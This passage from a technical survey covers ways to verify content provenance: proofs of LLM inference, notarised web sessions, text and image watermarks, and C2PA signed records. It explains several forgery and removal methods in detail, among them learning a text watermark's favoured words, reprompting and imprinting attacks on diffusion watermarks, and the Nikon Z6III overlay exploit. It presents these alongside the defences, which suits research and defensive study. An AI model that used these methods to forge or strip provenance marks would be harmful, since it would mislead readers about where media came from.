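The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last row comes from *Jolt Atlas* (2026). FlashProve's time per request depends on batching; *Maverick* (2026) quotes 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt, presumably for an unbatched request.

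Proofs became much faster to generate in 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than inference. By November, Solberg had measured Sable at 41 to 50 times slower than inference, and Anthropic had measured FlashProve at 72 to 94 times slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. At FlashProve's speed, that takes about nine seconds.

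The ratios for Sable and FlashProve use different baselines. Solberg compares proving with running the same whole-number model on his own software. Anthropic compares it with a standard serving program reading prompts. Reading prompts takes much less time per token than writing answers, so Anthropic's ratio would probably be lower for a request with a long answer.

Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. That could be acceptable for a contract review or a safety evaluation, but a chat service probably wouldn't pay it for every message. Its customers would also have to download 19 MB or more to check a few pages of text. Longer requests are a further obstacle, since FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens and Sable took 398 seconds for 16,384.

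Anthropic's researchers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure and to write a slow verifier. Most people would use the fast verifier, which is ordinary C++ code without that guarantee. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. A mismatch could give a forger the third route, a flaw in the software.

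Checks that take less computation give a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The client checks them in about 12 milliseconds, but because it checks so few values, it can miss a change elsewhere.

*Maverick* speeds up the customer's side of the work by checking matrix products. The customer has a secret random vector e and computes eᵀW in advance. When the server claims that y = W·x, the customer tests whether eᵀy equals (eᵀW)·x. The server does no extra work, and the customer stores 3.3 GB for a model whose weights take 400 GB. The test lets the customer check the server, but it cannot settle a dispute over a transcript, because a customer who knows e could invent a false y that passes.

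### What providers sign today

Anthropic's API has attached a signature to Claude's reasoning since 2025. When a developer sends the reasoning back with a later request, Anthropic's servers use the signature to confirm that nobody has changed it. The signature covers the reasoning, not the answer. Anthropic's documentation tells developers to treat the field as opaque, so outsiders cannot use it to check anything.

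Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each answer in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data. Sharif was proposing a standard to fill this gap, and FlashProve has not closed it. Ticong reports that the FlashProve repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* adds that developers would first have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release.

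### Proofs of a web session

Customers can get evidence of a model's answer without the provider's cooperation. The best-known method, TLSNotary, involves a third party called a notary. A saved session from an ordinary secure web connection does not prove what the server sent, because the customer and the server share the keys that protect the messages, so the customer could have forged the server's half.

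1. The customer connects to the provider's site, and the customer and the notary compute the session keys together, so that neither has a complete set. The provider sees an ordinary connection.
2. The customer sends the prompt and receives the answer. Only the customer can read them.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session without seeing the text.
4. The customer shows a verifier the session, or selected parts of it. The verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

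Using short prompts, Grigor and colleagues found that a request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation it took 6.6 seconds, because every request resends the whole history. The delay depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the size of the model. The method therefore works today with models that are far too large or too secret for a mathematical proof. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 KB of outgoing text per session, which a long conversation soon exceeds.

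The verifier now has to trust the notary. A notary that conspired with the customer, or a thief who had the notary's signing key, could forge an answer from any server. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the role among several independent parties or running the notary on attested hardware, which made sessions about 12% slower in their tests.

The proof also doesn't show which model ran, only that a certain server sent certain text, including whatever model name the server gave. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a reseller called RedPill, so a notary's signature on that session would show only what RedPill sent.

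They were mainly interested in agents whose operators cannot be trusted, since developers have impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for money. They built a trading agent that publishes a web-session proof with each decision, so that its operator cannot write the decision himself and attribute it to the model. The operator can still choose among genuine decisions, because the scheme does not show that a proof is recent, and he could ask the model the same question twenty times and publish only the answer he preferred.

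## Watermarks and their forgery

A signature is stored separately from the output it authenticates, so it is lost when someone pastes the text into an email or takes a screenshot of a picture. A watermark survives this because the generator hides it in the content itself, for example in the choice of words or in tiny variations of colour. A matching detector looks for it there.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that the watermark detector returns a p-value. A small p-value means that content without the watermark would rarely give a result this strong.

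### Favouring part of the vocabulary

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in 2023. Their program intervenes just before the model draws each token (treated here as a word).

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
2. The random numbers select a share γ of the vocabulary, say half, as favoured words. A different preceding word leads to a different selection.
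3. It multiplies the weight of every favoured word by a fixed factor, and the model draws the next word as usual.

If the favoured words together had a 50% chance, a factor of 1.86 raises it to 65%. Readers see nothing odd, because both halves of the vocabulary usually contain a suitable word. The detector has the key, so it can reconstruct the selections and count how many of the T words in a text are favoured. If g are,

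z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With 200 words and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If the detector finds 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

Short texts are harder to judge because z grows only with the square root of T. At the same 65% share, a 50-word text has a z of about 2.1, which roughly one unmarked text in 60 would reach by chance. Predictable text is also harder to judge. When the model is almost certain that "States" follows "United", changing the weights makes no difference, so that word adds no evidence. For the same reason, Susser and colleagues expect weaker watermarks in computer code than in stories.

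Google's SynthID also marks text, and Digital Trends reported in October 2024 that Google was making that part of the software freely available. SynthID leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how it picks from them. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate words. The key and the preceding words give every word in the vocabulary a secret score of 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring candidate wins, with a coin toss for ties. A word with probability p then wins with probability

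p² + 2p(1 − p) · ½ = p,

averaged over all possible scores. Each word therefore appears as often as it would without a watermark, whereas the 2023 method makes the model choose unlikely words more often than it otherwise would. The full system runs more candidates through a knockout tournament with several rounds of scores. The detector averages the scores of the words in a text. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text averages more. If the candidates are the same word, the tournament has nothing to choose between, so predictable text carries a weak mark here too.

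### Forging a text watermark

Watermark forgery means making content carry a watermark that the watermark's owner did not put there. A forger might do this to blame a company's model for a racist essay, or to pass off a genuine document as machine-written.

One way to forge a watermark is to learn its pattern by comparing a lot of marked text, which anyone can get by using the service, with text from a similar unmarked model. Suppose "old" normally follows "the" 10% of the time. Under the 2023 method with the factor above, it follows 13% of the time if it is a favoured word and 7% if it is not. After a thousand occurrences of "the", chance variation is about one percentage point, so the forger can tell which case applies. By repeating this for common words, the forger learns enough of the lists to write new text that passes the detector, without obtaining the key.

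The designer can make the lists harder to learn by having them depend on the four preceding words instead of one. The forger then needs many occurrences of each four-word sequence. But the mark becomes more fragile, since changing one word can now spoil the count for five words.

Another way is to edit marked text so that it says something else. In the 200-word text with 130 favoured words, a forger could insert "not" into the sentence "The vaccine is safe." In the worst case for the forger, "not" is unfavoured and the next word loses its favoured status, leaving 129 favoured words of 201. This lowers z from 4.2 to 4.0, so a detector with a threshold of 4 still attributes the text to the model, including a claim the model didn't make.

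Wang and colleagues mention defences that place a digital signature in the generated words or make the watermark depend on the text's meaning. One system, Bileve, reports text as tampered if it finds the watermark but the signature is invalid. Bileve would catch the inserted "not", but correcting a typing error could also break the signature.

### Marks in pictures

A program can watermark a finished picture by slightly changing its pixels in a pattern that a matching decoder recognises. This works for pictures from any source, but Wang and colleagues note that if the change is too small to see, someone can easily remove it by passing the picture through another image generator.

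Diffusion models allow a different method, which puts the watermark in the random noise that a picture is made from. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this noise is a list of 16,384 numbers. The model removes the noise step by step, following the prompt, until a picture remains. The model's owner can use a secret key to choose the starting numbers. If the steps involve no further randomness, the detector can run the model backwards from the picture, without knowing the prompt, to recover roughly the starting numbers and test whether they carry the mark. Compression and resizing make the recovery less accurate but usually leave enough of the mark to detect.

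Early schemes of this kind, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, repeat a fixed pattern across pictures. A forger can find the pattern by averaging many pictures, which cancels out their subjects but leaves the pattern. If the pattern has a strength of 0.05 and the pictures vary by about 1, averaging 10,000 pictures reduces the variation to about 0.01, well below the strength of the pattern.

Two newer schemes, the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++, prevent this. They put the mark only in the signs of the starting numbers (whether each is positive or negative) and use a fresh arrangement for every picture. Cryptographers call these watermarks undetectable because nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked pictures from unmarked ones more than negligibly better than by guessing, even after requesting many of them. Averaging pictures therefore doesn't reveal the mark.

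### Moving the noise to another picture

Undetectable watermarks can still be forged from a single example. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks that need one marked picture and any diffusion model, even one with a different architecture from the model that made the picture. The forger runs the diffusion model backwards on the marked picture to recover its starting noise, which contains the mark.

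- In reprompting, the forger generates a new picture from the recovered noise with a different prompt.
- In imprinting, the forger takes an existing picture, such as a news photograph, and adjusts it slightly many times until running the model backwards on it gives nearly the same noise as the marked picture.

Wang and colleagues tried both attacks, in which the forger never learns the key, on the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++. When the forger used the same model as the owner, the detectors accepted 92% to 97% of reprompted pictures and 98% to 100% of imprinted ones. When the forger used an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detectors accepted 69% to 87% of reprompted pictures and at least 98% of imprinted ones.

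Someone removing a watermark, unlike a forger, wants the detector to find nothing. A common method is to add some noise to the picture and let a diffusion model clean it up. In *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026), detectors found two older pixel-level marks in only 1% to 6% of pictures after this treatment, but found the mark that Ko and Kim place in the starting noise in 98%. According to the European Broadcasting Union's guide to detection tools (EBU), internet users have made tools that supposedly remove Google's SynthID marks. Because marks can be removed, and many generators never add one, a missing watermark is weak evidence of who made a picture.

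### Surviving edits without vouching for them

Susser and colleagues point out that watermarks on AI content work in the opposite way to digital signatures, because a watermark should still be detectable after the content has been considerably altered. Otherwise it would disappear when a social network compressed an image.

But the detector then accepts altered pictures, which can include forgeries. The amount of change is a poor guide to which alterations matter. Swapping one face can change the whole meaning of a photograph, yet it affects a much smaller area than brightening the picture, which changes nearly every pixel but little of the meaning.

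Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, explain that moving a detector's threshold to stop forgeries helps removal attacks, and vice versa, because forgeries raise the detector's score and removal attacks lower it. Their system, PAI, measures the direction in which the recovered noise deviates as well as the size of the deviation. They report 96.3% accuracy against forgeries and 99.0% against removal. Checking a picture with PAI requires the individual user's key, so it suits a person defending ownership of a picture better than a stranger trying to find out where one came from.

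A more direct remedy is to tie the watermark to what the picture shows. *SemBind* (2026) mixes a code for the picture's content into the signs of the starting noise, so the signs should no longer pass the watermark check when a forger moves them to a picture of something else. SemBind works well when the forger's model differs from the owner's, which its developers consider the more realistic case. That is reasonable for a company that keeps its model secret, but when a model is openly released, a forger can use the same model, and SemBind then accepts many more forgeries.

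### Tripwire-WM

Wang and colleagues' Tripwire-WM keeps the mark in the signs and records the picture's content in the magnitudes (the numbers without their signs). In the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++, the magnitudes are random values that carry no information.

The content record comes from a hashing network, a neural network that reduces a picture to 128 bits. It gives different bits for pictures made from different prompts but, unlike SHA-256, similar bits for pictures made from the same prompt. The record has to describe the picture it helps generate, so the owner generates each picture twice.

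1. The owner gives the picture a number that it never reuses and writes that number into the signs with the secret key.
2. The key and the picture's number determine a set of ordinary-looking random magnitudes. From the signs and these magnitudes, the owner generates a draft picture.
3. The hashing network reduces the draft to 128 bits. An error-correcting code spreads these over all 16,384 positions, so that the detector can recover them from imperfect data, and a secret random string masks the result.
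4. At each position, the owner keeps the magnitude if the bit is 0 and swaps it if the bit is 1. Swapping turns a magnitude larger than 90% of random ones into one larger than only 10% of them, so 1.64 becomes 0.13.
5. The owner generates the final picture from the signs and the new magnitudes.

Because the swap exchanges large and small values evenly, the magnitudes as a whole still look random, and Wang and colleagues prove that the watermark is undetectable if the original sign scheme is. Cryptanalysts have found weaknesses in the PRC scheme at practical settings, which would weaken this guarantee too.

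A forger who moves the noise also moves the old content record. To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to recover the noise, then reads the number from the noise's signs and the record from its magnitudes. It compares the record with the picture's hash. Each bit is weighted by its stability. If pⱼ is the chance that bit j differs between a draft and its final picture, a matching bit adds log(2(1 − pⱼ)) to the score and a mismatch adds log(2pⱼ). With pⱼ = 0.1, a match adds 0.59 and a mismatch subtracts 1.61. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of unaltered genuine pictures pass.

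The detector gives one of four verdicts: watermarked, unwatermarked, forged (the mark is present but the content does not match), or unverified (the mark is present but processing has made the record unreadable). It accepts only the first. The table shows how often Tripwire-WM and SemBind accepted forgeries made with the owner's own model, using captions from the MS-COCO photo collection and prompts users wrote for Stable Diffusion.

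| Prompts and sign scheme | Reprompted, SemBind | Reprompted, Tripwire-WM | Imprinted, SemBind | Imprinted, Tripwire-WM | Genuine, Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, PRC | 16.9% | 1.4% | 17.0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| MS-COCO, Gaussian Shading++ | 46.2% | 1.8% | 55.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| User prompts, PRC | 38.2% | 13.4% | 9.0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| User prompts, Gaussian Shading++ | 61.4% | 11.3% | 43.0% | 0% | 99.2% |

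The 1.8% maximum for reprompting holds only for the MS-COCO captions. On the user prompts, which differ more from the captions used to train the hashing network, Tripwire-WM accepted more than one in ten reprompted pictures. Each imprinting figure is based on 100 forgeries because imprinting takes a lot of computation. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. Wang and colleagues also ran SemBind themselves to compare it with their own system.

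The results would probably be worse against a determined forger, because the pictures were paired at random. Most of the reprompted pictures that passed had prompts close to that of the marked picture. Among the user prompts, the acceptance rate rose from 4% for the least similar tenth of pairs to between 24% and 27% for the most similar. The hashing network can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same scene with a different person would pass. A forger can exploit this by asking the service for a picture that resembles the intended forgery. For example, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a politician at a rally could request a picture of a man speaking at a rally and imprint its noise on the photograph.

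Tripwire-WM also reports forgeries, whereas SemBind gives the same result for a forgery it rejects as for any unmarked photograph, so the owner does not learn that someone is attacking its watermark. Tripwire-WM flagged 78% to 94% of reprompted pictures made with the owner's model and at least 98% of imprinted ones. The owner can use the number in the signs to identify which of its pictures the forger started from. The false alarm rate was 1.0% or less, even after blurring, compression and similar processing. The main drawbacks are that a second round of generation raises the time per picture from 3 to 6 seconds on one graphics processor, and that each check takes about 20 seconds.

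### Keeping the detector secret

These results depend on the assumptions that the forger has neither the watermark key nor the hashing network and cannot submit pictures to the detector. The key is an ordinary cryptographic secret, but no mathematical guarantee protects the hashing network.

Wang and colleagues measured how often forgeries would be accepted if details of the hashing network leaked. The network processes pictures with three publicly available image-recognition models, and an owner would choose its own set and keep the choice secret. A forger who guessed one of the three correctly and altered a reprompted picture to deceive it got at most 9.2% of forgeries accepted. A forger who knew all three got 60.2% accepted, and one who had the hashing network itself got 82.6%. An additional check, which lightly regenerates the picture and tests whether its hash changes, stopped all of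 these forgeries, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against a forger who knew about it.

Another approach looks for signs of forgery without changing the watermark. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, argue that a forger whose model differs from the owner's always leaves some distortion in the recovered noise. They treat the forger as someone copying a message through an imperfect channel and derive a minimum distortion,

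D ≥ D₀ + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I)).

Here R is the amount of information the forger can extract, σ² is the variance of the noise, and D₀ and I measure how much the two models differ. Extracting more information shrinks the second term towards zero, but D₀ remains. Lee and colleagues look for this distortion as changes in the overall direction of the recovered noise, treated as a single vector, and in its local structure.

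The theorem does not help if the forger has the owner's exact model, since D₀ is then zero. It also does not show that the distortion is large enough to recognise, or that it is larger than the distortion from honest processing. When Wang and colleagues tested the direction-based detector, it flagged 66% to 71% of reprompted pictures made with the older model but at most 34% of those made with the owner's model. It also flagged more than 95% of genuine pictures after blurring. The structure-based detector raised few false alarms but missed most forgeries.

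### Checks that anyone can run

Secret detectors leave outsiders dependent on whoever holds the key, as reporters found when they questioned Gemini about a doctored photograph. Ko and Kim's PP-Mark offers two forms of public check. In both, the producer publishes a value computed by hashing the prompt, the model's name, the random seed and the picture's size together with a secret key. This value determines a pattern at 1,000 positions in the starting noise.

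In score mode, the verifier runs the model backwards and measures how well the recovered noise matches the pattern. This takes 0.72 seconds and tolerates ordinary processing. In accept mode, the verifier also requires a zero-knowledge proof from the producer. The producer commits to its values at the 1,000 positions with a Merkle tree, and a hash that includes the picture's exact pixels selects 32 of those positions. The proof shows that the values at those 32 positions follow from the public value and a valid secret key. If 125 of the 1,000 positions were wrong, the check would have a 1.3% chance of missing them all.

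Ko and Kim gave a simulated forger full access to the detectors, so it could calculate which small pixel changes would raise the score. The detectors for all six rival watermarks then accepted every forgery, after an average of 2 to 22 rounds of changes. PP-Mark accepted 76% of forgeries in score mode and none in accept mode.

Accept mode resists forgery but does not tolerate edits. Changing any pixel changes the picture's hash, so the proof no longer matches, and the producer must make a new proof for a compressed copy. Each proof takes a projected 17 seconds to make and occupies 2.81 MB. PP-Mark therefore does not combine forgery resistance with tolerance for compression, because watermarks in the mode that survives compression can be forged once the detector is public. Accept mode behaves like a signature on the exact picture, and Ko and Kim say an ordinary signature would be simpler for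 verifying an unchanged picture from a trusted signer.

PP-Mark's proof adds evidence that the producer embedded the watermark. In the experiments, a producer who signed unmarked pictures passed a signature check every time. Adding a watermark score to the signature stopped this, but a forger who had stolen the signing key could still search for a public value whose pattern happened to match a given picture. About 0.7% of random values match, so with 10,000 tries per picture the forger always found one. PP-Mark's proof rejected these forgeries because the forger did not have the producer's separate watermark key.

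### SynthID in use

Google has marked AI-generated pictures with SynthID since 2023, and the EU's AI Act now requires machine-readable marks on AI output. According to Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026), Google says it has marked more than 180 billion pictures and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio. It handles over a million checks a day through its Gemini app, its search engine and the Chrome browser.

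In April 2026 a claim circulated that someone had reverse-engineered SynthID's picture watermark, which could mean that they had learned to detect, remove or forge it. Finding a regular pattern in Google's pictures shows that analysis can detect the mark, and weakening the pattern may remove it. Forgery requires Google's own detector to accept a mark that Google did not place. A claimant's home-made detector cannot test for this, because it may respond to a pattern that Google's detector does not use.

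Outsiders can now test such claims, because on October 7, 2026 Google opened its detector to everyone at synthid.com. It had been available to journalists and other selected testers since 2025. It checks pictures, video and sound, but not text. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners whose marks it recognises, with Apple to follow. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes the site's warning that "no signal is completely robust" and its advice to gather several pieces of evidence before deciding.

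A public detector also helps forgers. Each verdict on a watermark reveals a little about what the detector responds to, whereas checking a signature reveals nothing useful about the private key. A forger can submit an altered photograph, see whether it passes, adjust it and try again, or make many forgeries and publish one that passes. SynthID's users see only a verdict, which is much less information than Ko and Kim gave their simulated forger, so an attack through the website would need many more attempts. An intermediate answer, such as the "Unsure" that Full Fact received, reveals slightly more because it can show a forger that an attempt came close.

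Google allows each user about ten checks a day on the site. Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector* reports that the limit is meant to hinder people testing ways to remove the mark. The limit also slows forgers, but someone with a hundred accounts could make a thousand checks a day. It does little if the same check is less restricted in Gemini or Chrome.

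A low acceptance rate is weak protection against a forger who can keep trying. Suppose Tripwire-WM had a public detector with the same limit, and each reprompted picture had an independent 1.8% chance of passing. The forger would need about 56 attempts on average, which would take under six days with one account. About fifty of those attempts would raise an alert, which is a good reason for detectors to report forgeries as well as reject them.

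Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph may not need to forge a watermark. They can upload the photograph to Google's AI and ask for a slight improvement, which produces a nearly identical picture with a real SynthID mark. The detector then correctly reports that the media was "made or edited" with Google AI, but it does not distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file, but that inference would be wrong here, as it was for the sharpened picture of the US pilot in Kuwait.

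Susser and colleagues recommend using watermarks mainly to measure how much AI-generated material a website or music service contains, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease. If a music service found marks in 12,000 of 100,000 new songs, a few dozen forgeries or false detections would hardly change the estimate. The count would miss songs from generators that add no watermark, so it would be closer to a minimum than a total.

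## Signed provenance records for images and other media

A watermark can show that a particular company's software made a picture, but it can hold little other information. A news editor also wants to know which camera took a photograph, when, and what people did to it afterwards. The C2PA standard puts this history into a signed record called Content Credentials, which is normally embedded in the media file.

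### Inside a manifest

C2PA calls each record a manifest, the same word that model signers use for their lists of files. It describes a manifest as having three parts.

- The assertions are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds, and signers can add their own. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the record to the file.
- The claim collects the hashes of all the assertions.
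- The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim.

For assertions a₁ … aₙ, the claim is essentially C = (H(a₁), …, H(aₙ)) and the signature is σ = Sign(sk, C). A verifier checks σ, hashes each assertion and compares the results with C, then hashes the file and compares the result with the file hash that the record must include. As with a signed model, a forger who changes "edited" to "created" would also have to change the claim to match, which would invalidate the signature.

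The compulsory hash is known as a hard binding. A file can't contain a hash of itself, so the hash skips the bytes that hold the manifest. Signers may exclude other bytes too, so that someone can later remove private details without invalidating the record. Anyone can also alter those bytes. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, took a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which kept the location in excluded bytes, and changed the location. A checking tool that C2PA had certified displayed the false location without a warning. The Pixel 10 had been the first device to reach the highest security level in C2PA's certification programme, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. (The initiative promotes C2PA and publishes free software for it.)

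A hard binding also fails when a website recompresses a picture, even if nobody can see the difference. C2PA therefore allows a looser link called a soft binding, which is either a watermark containing an identifier or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. Software uses it to search an online store for a copy of the lost manifest.

A soft binding only helps a verifier find a manifest. The manifest's exact hash won't match the recompressed picture, so the verifier still has to decide whether the two belong together. C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found by fingerprint. Manifests found by watermark need the same care, because a forger could copy an identifying watermark onto another picture and lead people to a genuine manifest that belongs to a different image.

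### Time-stamps

Signing certificates expire, often while people still care about the picture. To keep a record valid for longer, the signer sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The time-stamp serves the same purpose as the time of a Sigstore log entry. A camera can sign offline, and someone can add the time-stamp later if the certificate has not yet expired.

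Time-stamps are optional, and a record without one becomes invalid when its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image, from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State, that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

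They also found that an attacker can replace a time-stamp, because the time-stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the attacker can presumably make a picture look newer but not older. A photograph of last year's flood could pass as this week's if its certificate was still valid. The camera's own capture time might contradict the new time-stamp, but the checking tools displayed the replacement without noting that it might not be the original. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting time-stamped statements among the signed assertions, where replacing them would break the signature.

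### Who may sign

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the certificate authorities on C2PA's trust list issue certificates to products such as cameras and editing programs. A second list covers time-stamping authorities.

To obtain a certificate, a product's maker joins C2PA's conformance programme, signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that the product meets the standard and protects its key. The certificate records the product's assurance level, which reflects the security requirements it met. C2PA's *FAQs* describe this process as a conformance and security evaluation. Golaszewski and colleagues call certification largely self-reported, and their full analysis found that the programme's first version certified products without technical review. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation group, support this criticism, listing "self-assertion"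 as a feature of the interim release. C2PA's description and the critics' could both be accurate if the evaluation consisted mainly of reading documents the maker supplied.

Early products used an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on January 1, 2026. C2PA's public checking site, Verify, still used that list after the freeze, so it would have reported an unknown signer for a file from a product certified only under the new list. A tool using the new list would have accepted the same file.

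### One photograph from camera to platform

Canon began offering news organisations a C2PA system for its EOS R1 camera in May 2026, after Reuters had tested it (Canon, 2026). The camera writes the date, time, location and settings into a manifest and signs it. The date comes from the camera's own clock, which Canon does not guarantee is right, so a wrongly set clock would produce a valid signature on a false date. Canon's system then adds a trusted time-stamp, which proves that the picture existed by that time, though the photographer may have taken it much earlier.

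A picture editor then crops the photograph, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. An editing program that supports C2PA checks the camera's manifest, records the result and writes a second manifest with its own hash and signature. The second manifest lists the original photograph as its "parent". The file contains both manifests, but a verifier can check only the newer one's hash against the cropped picture.

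A reader who sees only the crop therefore relies on the editing program to link it to the camera. C2PA says in its FAQs that fully checking an earlier version requires that version's data. Reuters can do this if it keeps the original file, but the reader can't.

| What happens to the photograph | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Kept |
| An editor that supports C2PA crops it | Extended by a new manifest |
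| An editor without C2PA changes it but leaves the old manifest inside | Broken, because the hash no longer matches |
| A social network makes a smaller copy without a manifest | Stripped, unless a soft binding leads to a stored copy |
| A reader takes a screenshot | Stripped, with the same exception |

C2PA reports that platforms that do not support its standard routinely remove or corrupt records when they resize pictures. A forger can also remove a record deliberately, and C2PA states that its design does not protect against complete removal. As long as so many genuine pictures lose their records, a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

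Sony tries to avoid the loss by hosting a report on its own website, where the owner can share it as a link. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that the service, previously for newsrooms, opened to individual photographers in December 2026. Its US customers also need a camera licence costing $24.99 a year. Platforms cannot strip the report because it was never in the image file, but readers have to follow the link and compare the picture there with the one they were sent.

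### The Nikon Z6III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera, which added C2PA signing (Nikon, 2025). Registered owners loaded a certificate into the camera through Nikon's online service. By September 4, owner Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). He used the overlay function, which combines two exposures and lets the photographer choose the first from the memory card.

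1. With a second Z6III that had no certificate, he photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!"
2. He moved the memory card to the camera with the certificate and selected this photograph as the first exposure.
3. He took the second exposure with the lens cap on, which gave a black frame.
4. The camera combined the two. Because the black frame added nothing visible, the result was a picture of the graphic, and the camera signed it.

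The Content Authenticity Initiative's checking tool accepted the picture. Horshack had used the second route of forgery, which is to get an honest signer to sign something false. He had not stolen the key or broken any cryptography.

He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, converting it into Nikon's raw file format so the camera treated it as a photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) calls the signed result a 1:1 digital copy of the AI image.

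A simpler trick is to photograph a picture displayed on a high-quality screen. Some Sony cameras record a depth map to counter this. PetaPixel's *Sony’s Camera Verify Website Now Supports Authenticated Video Sharing* (2026) describes a page that displays the map while a video plays, to show that the subject was not a flat screen. Horshack used the memory card instead of a screen to get his picture into the camera.

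PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes Nikon's September 5 notice suspending the service. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered owners that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the cameras. Credentials on pictures the owners had already taken, including genuine photographs, could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

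The suspension prevented owners from installing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could continue signing. The certificate disappeared only when the owner connected the camera to Nikon's service, so a forger could keep it by leaving the camera offline. Revocation was meant to cover such cases, but the checking tools did not look up revocations by default. When Horshack forced the lookup, his forgeries failed the check. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the lookup automatic.

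C2PA had made the lookup optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is asking the certificate authority about a single certificate, which could reveal to the authority that someone is examining a picture from a particular camera. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer lists of all revoked certificates, which a verifier could download and search privately, but the standard forbids these. C2PA instead recommends that the signing program attach evidence that its certificate was valid when it signed. This would not have exposed forgeries signed before Nikon revoked the certificates, since the certificates were still valid then.

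Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. In 2026 they checked one of Horshack's signed AI images with two C2PA-certified tools. Adobe's tool reported a valid signature, Verifieddit reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

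There is little sign that Nikon's service has returned. In May 2026 DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* described Nikon as still working on authenticity functions. Nikon has since released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III, but What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists neither the authenticity service nor a fix to the overlay function among the changes.

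### A signed record that contradicts the watermark

A picture can have both a C2PA manifest and a watermark, and the industry recommends combining them. Because the two are checked separately, the results can contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such contradictions, which they call an Integrity Clash, in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*.

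In one experiment, researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, and marked them with Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They signed the pictures with one of two C2PA manifests. The honest manifest listed the action as "created", named the image model and gave the source as a trained AI system. The misleading one listed the action as "edited", named the program as "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source field. C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture.

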